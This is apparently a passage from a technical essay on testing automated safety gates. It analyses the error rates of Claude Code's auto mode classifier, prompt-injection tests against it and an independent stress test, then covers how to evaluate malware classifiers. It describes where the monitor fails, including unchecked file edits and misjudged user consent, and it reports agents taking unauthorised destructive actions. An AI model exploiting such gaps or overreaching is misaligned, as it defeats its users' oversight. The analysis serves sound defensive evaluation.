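According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. It then allows most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the project folder other than protected ones, such as Claude Code's own configuration. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and edits to files outside the project folder.

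The exemption for edits keeps routine coding fast. Anthropic reasons that developers can review edits through version control, software that records every change to a project. A user's rules could also let dangerous commands bypass the classifier, for instance by allowing any Python program, so auto mode ignores such broad rules.

The classifier is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages, a file of project instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains both omissions. An agent's explanation might persuade the classifier to allow something harmful, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Results can include web pages and files in which an attacker has planted instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Planted text misled several of the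 malware classifiers described earlier, but it cannot directly mislead a classifier that never receives it. The agent does read the results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if it finds anything suspicious.

Anthropic's classifier was also less accurate on a test of overreaching actions when it received the agent's messages and the results. A version that received only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

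The disadvantage is that the classifier lacks context. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it made up.

### A fast check and a slow one

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs immediately. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

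Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| | Real commands wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Invented attempts to send data out missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the first flagged, so it can remove false positives but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

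The size of the increase in misses is uncertain because there were only 52 overreaching actions. The 17% rate is nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of misses out of 52. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.

The value of the second stage depends on how often agents overreach. Suppose, for illustration, that they do so in one of every 1,000 checked actions. In 100,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks and let about 10 more harmful actions through. It is worth using unless letting a harmful action through is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, so the second stage makes sense for most commands, but probably not for one that could erase a company's production database.

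In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes) has not asked it to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

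### Denials and missing verdicts

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total.

These limits would be unworkable with the first stage alone. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 wrong denials after about 235 harmless actions on average. At 0.4%, it would reach 20 after about 5,000.

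In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. By September, it skipped the blocked action and let the agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false positives, but the limits no longer stop an unattended agent that keeps proposing harmful actions.

When the classifier is unreachable, auto mode blocks the action and sends the agent a message that names the cause where possible, such as a timeout or an overloaded server. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier, Claude Code may shorten it or, in some interactive sessions, ask the user to decide. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks the action as part of its response to the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code denies the action if that check returns no verdict, and stops the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

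In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login could make every check fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until the login was renewed. A separate safety filter also sometimes refused to process the classifier's request, and Claude Code counted the refusal as a verdict against the action. Claude Code now tells the agent that such a refusal is not a judgment about the action and leaves it out of the denial count.

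Users of Claude Code can install scripts, called hooks, that alter a command before it runs. If a hook changes a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the review no longer covers what would run.

### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's case for auto mode depends on how commands were approved before it. People who answer dozens of permission prompts a day may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts. Its August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97% and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

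Users who approve nearly every command may still be paying attention, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. But users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates measure different things.

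A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

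The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining counts follow:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode stopped alone.

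Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the rate may also fall because testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Choosing the position of the dangerous command at random would rule out this second explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

The study shows that people can overlook even a clearly dangerous command when they are working through a series of prompts. It is weaker evidence about developers doing their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer might also recognise the name of the company's production database, which a stranger would not. But people may take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the study cannot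 show which of these effects is larger.

Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for this study. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the ambiguous requests that led to most of the misses in March.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covered developers doing their own work. However, the developers chose their own permission modes, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they do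 not measure the risk in an ordinary session.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that overreach or make honest mistakes, but it also has to stop agents that an attacker has misled. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Apollo never shared with Anthropic. In that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

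Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Auto-review, a permission mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A company called Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each one ten times. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| | Permission checks off | Permission checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

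The comparison is weak evidence of which permission system is better. Anthropic's models resisted nearly all the attacks without any checks, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between 0% and 5.83% therefore reflects the models at least as much as the permission systems, and Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying model.

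Other choices may also have affected the result. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, and it is unclear which company this favoured. Both agents used a browser connection built for the test, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. The test did not include a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

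With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Based on the 72 scenarios alone, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could contain a successful attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

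### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in simulated computer systems, such as deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs and restarting services. Each task had a list of targets the agent could change, and similar targets it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another job for the same ticket belonged to someone else.

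The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A "miss" here means that auto mode allowed an unauthorised action:

| Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | Authorised | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| All 253 | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, so chance alone cannot explain the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues say the two rates are not directly comparable, because their test measures performance at the boundary of what a user has authorised, not in everyday use.

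The difference in scenarios explains part of the gap. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, whereas the stress test repeatedly placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The right answer often depended on who owned a job or file. An agent usually learns this from the results of its commands, which the classifier does not receive. The test therefore concentrated on a weakness that Anthropic had also found in its own misses, where the classifier had difficulty judging whether the user's consent covered a particular action.

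The two tests also labelled actions differently. Anthropic's set included an action only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later, so the set probably contains few subtle errors that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues counted every action outside a fixed list of permitted targets. Claude Opus, a language model, applied this rule, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. At the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of all 253 labels would be disputed, so the true uncertainty is larger. But none of the six disputes was about an unauthorised target, so they do not undermine the main finding.

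The third difference is that auto mode allowed file edits without checking them. Some project files in the test recorded the state of the simulated systems, so editing one could have the same effect as running a command. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tools available, not trying to avoid the classifier. The exemption raised the overall miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%, which explains about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the miss rates in this test and Anthropic's. It also lowered the overall false-positive rate, since auto mode never blocks an action it doesn't check.

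The four kinds of task gave very different results. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those 78 were file edits. Without these tasks, the miss rate would have been 64%. Most wrong blocks came from tasks that involved restarting services, where auto mode stopped 13 of 40 authorised actions.

The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks. The difference is four tasks out of 128, with only one run of each, so it could easily be due to chance.

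These results cover one agent model and auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more context. For example, when a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, the input Claude Code sends the classifier now shows whether there are any. These changes may have lowered the miss rate, but the exemption for file edits remains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compared auto mode with other ways of approving commands, used a more recent version in which edits in the working folder still skipped the classifier. The study also replaced Anthropic's classifier model with a version of GPT-5.6, so it did not test the default configuration.

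*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses a more focused test, which varies only the evidence that the user is authorised and keeps the request, the policy and the effect fixed. For example, a manager might have delegated the task to the person asking in one version and withdrawn that permission in another. A classifier that reacts only to how dangerous a command looks will give both versions the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong.

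### Limits that do not depend on the classifier

Anthropic says that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It compares auto mode with switching off permission checks, and for people who would otherwise do that, a system that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a clear improvement. It may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

Developers can protect the most important systems with fixed rules, which Claude Code applies before it exempts edits or calls the classifier. A rule can forbid an action or require a person's approval, and it could also cover project files that control live systems. Such rules are more reliable than telling the agent "don't push" during a conversation. The classifier treats that statement as a reason to block, but the statement can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

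Asking a person also helps with false positives. In the stress test, the classifier wrongly blocked 9.2% of authorised actions on low-impact targets and 34.8% on high-impact ones. It still missed 74.7% of the unauthorised high-impact actions. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the user appears to have authorised a high-risk action, the system should ask for confirmation instead of refusing. If only these actions produce a prompt, the user has far fewer prompts to read and may read each one more carefully.

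A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, limits the damage when the classifier wrongly approves a command. It can also reduce approval fatigue. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxes take work to configure, and some tasks need access to outside systems. For those tasks, the developer can give the agent an account with only the permissions it needs. If the account can read a production database but not change it, the agent cannot delete the data through that account, even if the classifier approves the command.

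## How should an automated gate be tested before it acts?

Before a gate may act alone, its operator needs to know how many mistakes it will make in real traffic. A low error rate does not answer this, because harmful items are usually rare. Suppose a gate handles 10 million items a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful items and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it makes 950 right blocks and about 10,000 wrong ones, so only 8.7% of its blocks are right. Other false-positive rates give these results:

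| False-positive rate | Right blocks per day | Wrong blocks per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 950 | 10 | 99% |

Catching more of the harmful items hardly changes the last column. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 9.1% of blocks would be correct even if the gate caught all 1,000 harmful items.

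The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by its error rates while ignoring how rare real events are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to software that searches a computer's activity records for break-ins. He assumed a million records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software detects every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means only 66% of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. An automated gate has no such officer, so the enforcement point carries out every wrong verdict.

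Developers should report the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. The operator can work out that false-positive rate from the traffic and the number of errors staff can repair. If staff can repair 100 wrong blocks a day and the gate checks 10 million harmless items a day, it may flag at most 0.001% of them.

Summary scores can hide large differences between detectors at low false-positive rates. In the study by Basciano and colleagues, two malware detectors scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.43% and 99.46% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the first caught 46.6% of the malware and the second 59.2%. At a rate of 1.45%, the second had caught 93.5%. Even the 0.1% results are uncertain, because 0.1% of the harmless test files was only six files. The researchers also used the test results to choose the threshold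 that gave the 0.1% rate, whereas an operator has to set the threshold in advance.

Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless items. If the true rate were 0.001%, a gate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300,000 harmless items, so a test of that size with no flags gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%. The items have to be varied, since 300,000 copies of ten programs would establish very little.

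### Why offline results look too good

An offline test runs the classifier on stored items with known labels. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, and every paper had at least three. In 60% of the papers, the data did not represent the real problem well. In 57%, the model learned from information it would not have in practice, and in 10%, the labels were inaccurate.

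Ignoring dates is one way to give a model such information. In cross-validation, a common method, researchers shuffle their items and divide them into, say, ten parts. They train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Malware comes in families of related programs, so the training parts usually contain a relative of almost everything in the test part. A live gate also receives programs from families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

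*TESSERACT* (2018) measured the difference with two detectors of Android malware on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version with the same main title, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. In both studies, about 10% of the apps were malware. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Study | Detector | Dates shuffled | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
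|---|---|---|---|
| *TESSERACT*, 2018 | First | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| *TESSERACT*, 2018 | Second | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin, a linear model | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin, a neural network | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Both studies set three rules for a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item. The harmful and harmless items must come from the same period, or the model may learn to recognise the period. The test must also contain a realistic share of harmful items.

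Basciano and colleagues ran into the problem behind the second rule. In a pilot, the year a program was compiled was enough on its own to rank a malicious file above a harmless one 83% of the time, so they removed dates from the descriptions the models read. But their harmless files had no reliable dates, so they could put only the malware in time order.

Breaking the third rule can make a poor detector look good. Kan and colleagues trained two detectors on data that was 90% malware. On a test set with 10% malware, each had an F1 score of 0.39. On a test set with 90% malware, the scores rose to 0.80 and 0.84. The same detectors found about the same share of malware in both tests, but the second test had fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake.

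Duplicates can inflate results too. Malware writers release many slightly different copies of one program, and a model can score well on one copy by memorising another in the training data. Basciano and colleagues grouped the 57,293 files in BODMAS, a public malware collection, by their executable code and kept one file from each group, which removed 79.8% of the collection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a model for finding security flaws in code whose F1 score fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicates and mislabelled samples.

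Real traffic also contains copies, so a test without them can underestimate how much a gate will catch. An operator needs one figure for ordinary traffic, including copies, and another for items that resemble nothing in the training data.

Wrong labels are harder to remove, because researchers rarely know which files are malicious. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labeled 3.2 million files using antivirus results from when each file first reached VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later, since scanners often change their verdicts. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded the files in between.

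Discarding disputed files makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. *TESSERACT* also left out disputed apps, which made up about 13% of its source collection. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain items from test data, because a live gate must decide on them too. A tester can keep them in a separate group and have specialists examine a random sample.

### What newer malware datasets show

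EMBER2024 follows several of these rules. It covers Windows, Android and Linux programs as well as PDFs, with equal numbers of files for each of 64 weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. The detector caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the gate described above would make about 100,000 wrong blocks a day.

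The decline that *TESSERACT* found over several years hardly appears in EMBER2024's 12-week test. This may be due more to the shortness of the test than to progress in detection. A test period should be at least as long as the gate will run between retrainings. EMBER2024 removes near-duplicates only within each week, so near-copies of training files may remain in the test set.

The dataset has a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues combined these with the harmless test files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The area fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on the challenge test.

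Part of that fall comes from the base rate, because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the challenge test. The chance that a malicious file scored above a harmless one does not depend on the base rate, and it fell less, from 99.7% to 95.4%. The challenge files were also harder to detect. In another test, the malware came from 75 families absent from the training data and made up only 0.9% of the files. The detector scored 0.899, even though the lower share of malware made high precision harder to achieve.

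A change in the source of the files can matter as much as a change in their date. Basciano and colleagues applied their most accurate combined detector to malware from SOREL-20M, another public collection, without changing the threshold. It caught 54.8% of these files, compared with 93.5% from BODMAS. A simple classifier that used extracted facts and no language model caught 66.5%, with a slightly higher false-positive rate of 1.9% against 1.45%. Before paying for the more complex detector, an operator should compare it with a simple one on files from the organisation's own traffic.

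### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a gate on a stored collection of attacks measures how it handles attacks designed for another system. If testers altered the files to fool an old model, almost any change to that model may stop those files from working, even if the new model is no harder to fool. In the bank-fraud tests described earlier, the random forest caught nearly all the ordinary artificial fraud but missed most of the payments chosen by an adapting attacker.

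In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and can change their approach after each failure. The operator may withhold secrets, such as encryption keys, that a real attacker would not have. The operator sets a budget of time and attempts and records how the testers' success rate grows as they use it up. A single percentage, like the 20% success rate that remained in the Gmail study, is not enough.

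Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many published tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Someone who can steal a model's weights can often do more damage in simpler ways, and malware authors already have ordinary tools for disguising their programs. They cite an evaluation in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

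Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that run on customers' own machines, because an attacker can take the software apart. In one such case, researchers extracted the allow-list from the antivirus product Cylance and added text from it to malicious files, which then passed as harmless.

The objection is a good reason to test the simple routes too, such as delivery around the filter or through an exempt folder. It is a weaker reason to leave out attacks on the model, because a 33% success rate is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of files.

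A more robust model may also make more ordinary mistakes, so testers have to report both effects. Suppose a normal model is right about a share *A* of ordinary items but wrong about every attack. Attacks make up a share *p* of the traffic, and all mistakes cost the same. If a robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary items, Raff and colleagues calculate that it is worthwhile only if its accuracy is lower by less than:

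*A* × *p*

If accuracy is 95% and 1% of items are attacks, the limit on the robust model's extra mistakes is 0.95 percentage points. In the gate that handles 10 million items a day, at most 0.01% are attacks, so the limit is about 950 extra mistakes a day. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the limit is about ten times as high.

### Testing the version that will run

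EMBER2024 provides measurements of each file but not the files, which researchers have to download from VirusTotal. A test that uses only the measurements skips the unpacker, the file-type check and the enforcement point. A pipeline test covers these steps by sending real files through the normal entry point and checking what reaches the destination.

The test also has to count items that get no verdict. In the main test by Basciano and colleagues, the analysis tools failed to produce a complete record for 1,001 files, 971 of them harmless. The researchers gave these files a separate status and left them out of the error rates, which was sensible for comparing models. But the 971 files were 13.7% of all harmless test files, and a fail-closed gate would have held back every one of them. The combined detector wrongly flagged only about 90.

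Small changes between the laboratory and the live system can move scores across the threshold. When Basciano and colleagues moved one detector from a workstation to a laptop, they had to compress the model's weights. The detector still ranked files well, but at the old threshold it caught 52.2% of the malware instead of 90.3%, and its false-positive rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%.

The wording of a question to a language model can matter just as much. Rephrasing the single question about whether a program was malware changed 26% of one model's verdicts on average, and 19% of the combined detector's. Retraining can also go wrong. In a stability test, two of five training runs stopped too early and produced versions that caught 50% and 61% of the malware, while the other three caught about 90%. The poor runs stood out on the validation data, so a check before release would have identified them.

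An operator should repeat the test whenever the model, its compression, its instructions or its threshold changes. The test needs enough examples of each file type or kind of action. Even with all 52 overreaching commands pooled, the miss rate in Anthropic's test was uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

### Breaking the gate on purpose

A gate can pass all these tests and still approve everything when its model crashes. Fault injection checks for this failure. The operator causes a fault, sends items with known correct verdicts through the gate, and records what the enforcement point does with each.

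| Fault to cause | What to record | Result that should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the model | Whether items wait, pass or bounce, and how soon an alarm arrives | Items pass with a label that says they are clean |
| Corrupt the settings or exceed their size limit | Which version of the settings the gate uses afterwards | The gate starts with an empty rule list or a default threshold |
| Delay the answer past its deadline | What happens at the deadline and when the late verdict arrives | A command runs or a file disappears without a valid verdict |
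| Replace the score with an invalid number | The status that reaches the enforcement point | The invalid number counts as a low or high score |
| Make one scanner in ten fail | Whether the alarm identifies the failing scanner | The average looks normal and nobody gets a warning |
| Move the clock forward a year | Whether version numbers, certificates and expiry dates still work | Every scanner stops at the same moment |
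| Fill the queue with slow items | How many items the gate discards and whether it counts them | Items vanish without a log entry |

Several of these faults have already happened. The oversized settings file resembles Cloudflare's failure in November 2025. That fault was intermittent, so testers should switch each fault on and off as well as leave it on. Moving the clock forward would have exposed the Exchange Server bug before New Year.

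The expected result for each kind of action has to be in writing before the test. Otherwise, staff may look at whatever the gate did and decide it was reasonable.

The operator should first test the gate on a copy of the system, where it logs the name of each file it would have deleted instead of deleting it. The operator can then repeat the safer tests on a small part of the live system, because a copy may have different time limits, permissions or traffic. Each test should continue until the gate has recovered and cleared any backlog of held items.

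### What happened to the items it blocked?

Once the gate is live, its performance becomes harder to measure because its own decisions determine which items get a label. If the gate lets a payment through, the bank may later learn from the customer that the payment was fraudulent, but if the gate blocks it, nobody finds out what would have happened. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

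The effect on the data can be large. In the gate with 10 million items a day, 50 harmful items get through among almost 10 million harmless ones. An analyst who studied only what got through would estimate that 1 item in 200,000 is harmful, when the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The threat would appear 20 times rarer than it is, and the gate might look unnecessary. These data would also contain very few examples of the harmful items that the gate had stopped for use in retraining the model.

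Complaints reveal only some of the gate's wrong blocks. The sender of a blocked invoice may complain, but a visitor whom a website turns away may go elsewhere without complaining. Attackers can also complain, hoping that staff will release their files.

The problem is less severe for files than for payments. If the gate keeps a blocked file, a specialist can examine it later. A blocked agent command falls in between, because an investigator can often establish who owned the target but may not be able to tell what the user wanted.

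### Shadow running, random release and audits

In shadow running, a new gate receives live traffic and records its verdicts, but the enforcement point ignores them. The old gate, or a person, still makes the decisions. This exposes the new gate to real traffic and load before it can do any damage.

In the running example, the new gate would flag almost 11,000 items on the first day. Specialists could label a random sample of 400. If 35 were harmful, the operator would know that roughly 6% to 12% of the flags were right, a rate low enough to stop the launch. The trial should last several weeks and include the busiest period, since traffic at the end of a month or before a holiday can be very different.

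In a shadow run, the new gate has to receive the same items as the old one. If it receives only what the old gate lets through, nobody learns how it would handle the rest. Even a long shadow run does not test the enforcement point, and it gives attackers no refusals from the new gate to learn from, so they have no reason to adapt to it yet.

Random release measures the missing outcomes directly. The gate lets through a small random share of the items it would normally block, and the operator observes what happens. Suppose 4,000 blocks a day involve low scores and small possible losses. Releasing 2% of them gives 2,400 items in 30 days. If 96 turn out to be harmful, about 4% of these blocks were right and the rest stopped harmless items. The test also lets through those 96 harmful items, which the gate would otherwise have blocked.

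The choice of which items to release must be random and hard to predict. If staff release the items that look innocent, the result will be too favourable to those items. An attacker could also send thousands of items hoping that some are released, so the gate should limit releases for each sender.

Random release is suitable for web requests and small payments, where the operator can bear the loss. It is unsuitable for malware that would reach someone's computer, payments prohibited by sanctions, and irreversible agent commands. For files, having a specialist examine them on an isolated machine is safer, though some malware may behave differently there.

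To audit for attacks that the gate missed, the operator has specialists carefully label a random sample of allowed items. Raff and colleagues recommend this for any deployed model because it puts a probable upper limit on the share of attacks in the traffic.

That limit is useful when attacks are fairly common but loose when they are rare. If specialists find nothing harmful among 3,000 allowed items, the operator can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 0.1%. At 10 million items a day, that limit still allows for 10,000 missed items, ten times the number of harmful items that arrive. To confirm that no more than 50 get through, specialists would have to check about 600,000 items and find none harmful. Sampling suspicious items more heavily saves work here too, but part of the sample has to stay purely random, or the audit will miss harmful items with very low scores.

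The auditors also need to make different mistakes from the gate. Many organisations will be tempted to have another language model label the sample. Ghanem proposes checking whether two systems fail together by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first system's errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If an auditing model misses 10% of planted harmful files but 40% of those that got past the gate, the ratio is 4, and the audit would find far fewer of the gate's misses than its general accuracy suggests. Using a model from a different supplier may not solve this, because both companies may have trained their models on the same public data.

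Shadow running comes first because it changes nothing for users. Audits should continue for as long as the gate runs. Random release of some blocked items can settle questions about them that no other evidence can.

### Evidence to demand before launch

The more power a gate will have, the more evidence should be required first. A gate can start by only quarantining files, then be allowed to delete them once the operator has seen which files people need back. No single standard fits every gate, so the figures below are suggestions for the gate that handles 10 million items a day with a limit of 100 wrong blocks.

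| Test | Failure it can reveal | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered test, with and without duplicates | The model knows old items but misses new ones | Recall for each month at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, over at least the time between retrainings |
| Large test on harmless items | Too many wrong blocks at real volume | No flags among 300,000 varied items, or at most four among a million. Before deletion: no flags on any important system object |
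| Test on new families and a second source | Good results that depend on one dataset | Separate recall for each group, next to the result of a simple classifier |
| Adaptive attack | A defence that stops only old attacks | The success rate after 1, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Before approval: a limit on what one wrongly approved command can damage |
| Test of the whole pipeline | Faults in unpacking, labels, compression or enforcement | The right action at the destination for every file type, with missing verdicts counted |
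| Fault injection | Accidental approval, deletion or mass blocking | A written result for every fault. Before deletion or approval: no such action without a valid verdict in any run |
| Shadow running | Live traffic or load that differs from the test | Several weeks of verdicts, with labels for a random sample of the flags |
| Random release | Wrong blocks that nobody reports | For low-risk blocking only: the share of released items that proved harmless |
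| Audit of allowed items | Harmful items that the gate misses | An upper limit on misses that the organisation can bear, from auditors who do not share the gate's model |
| Restoration drill | Deletions that nobody can reverse | Before deletion: full recovery of test files and settings by the staff who would do it in an emergency |
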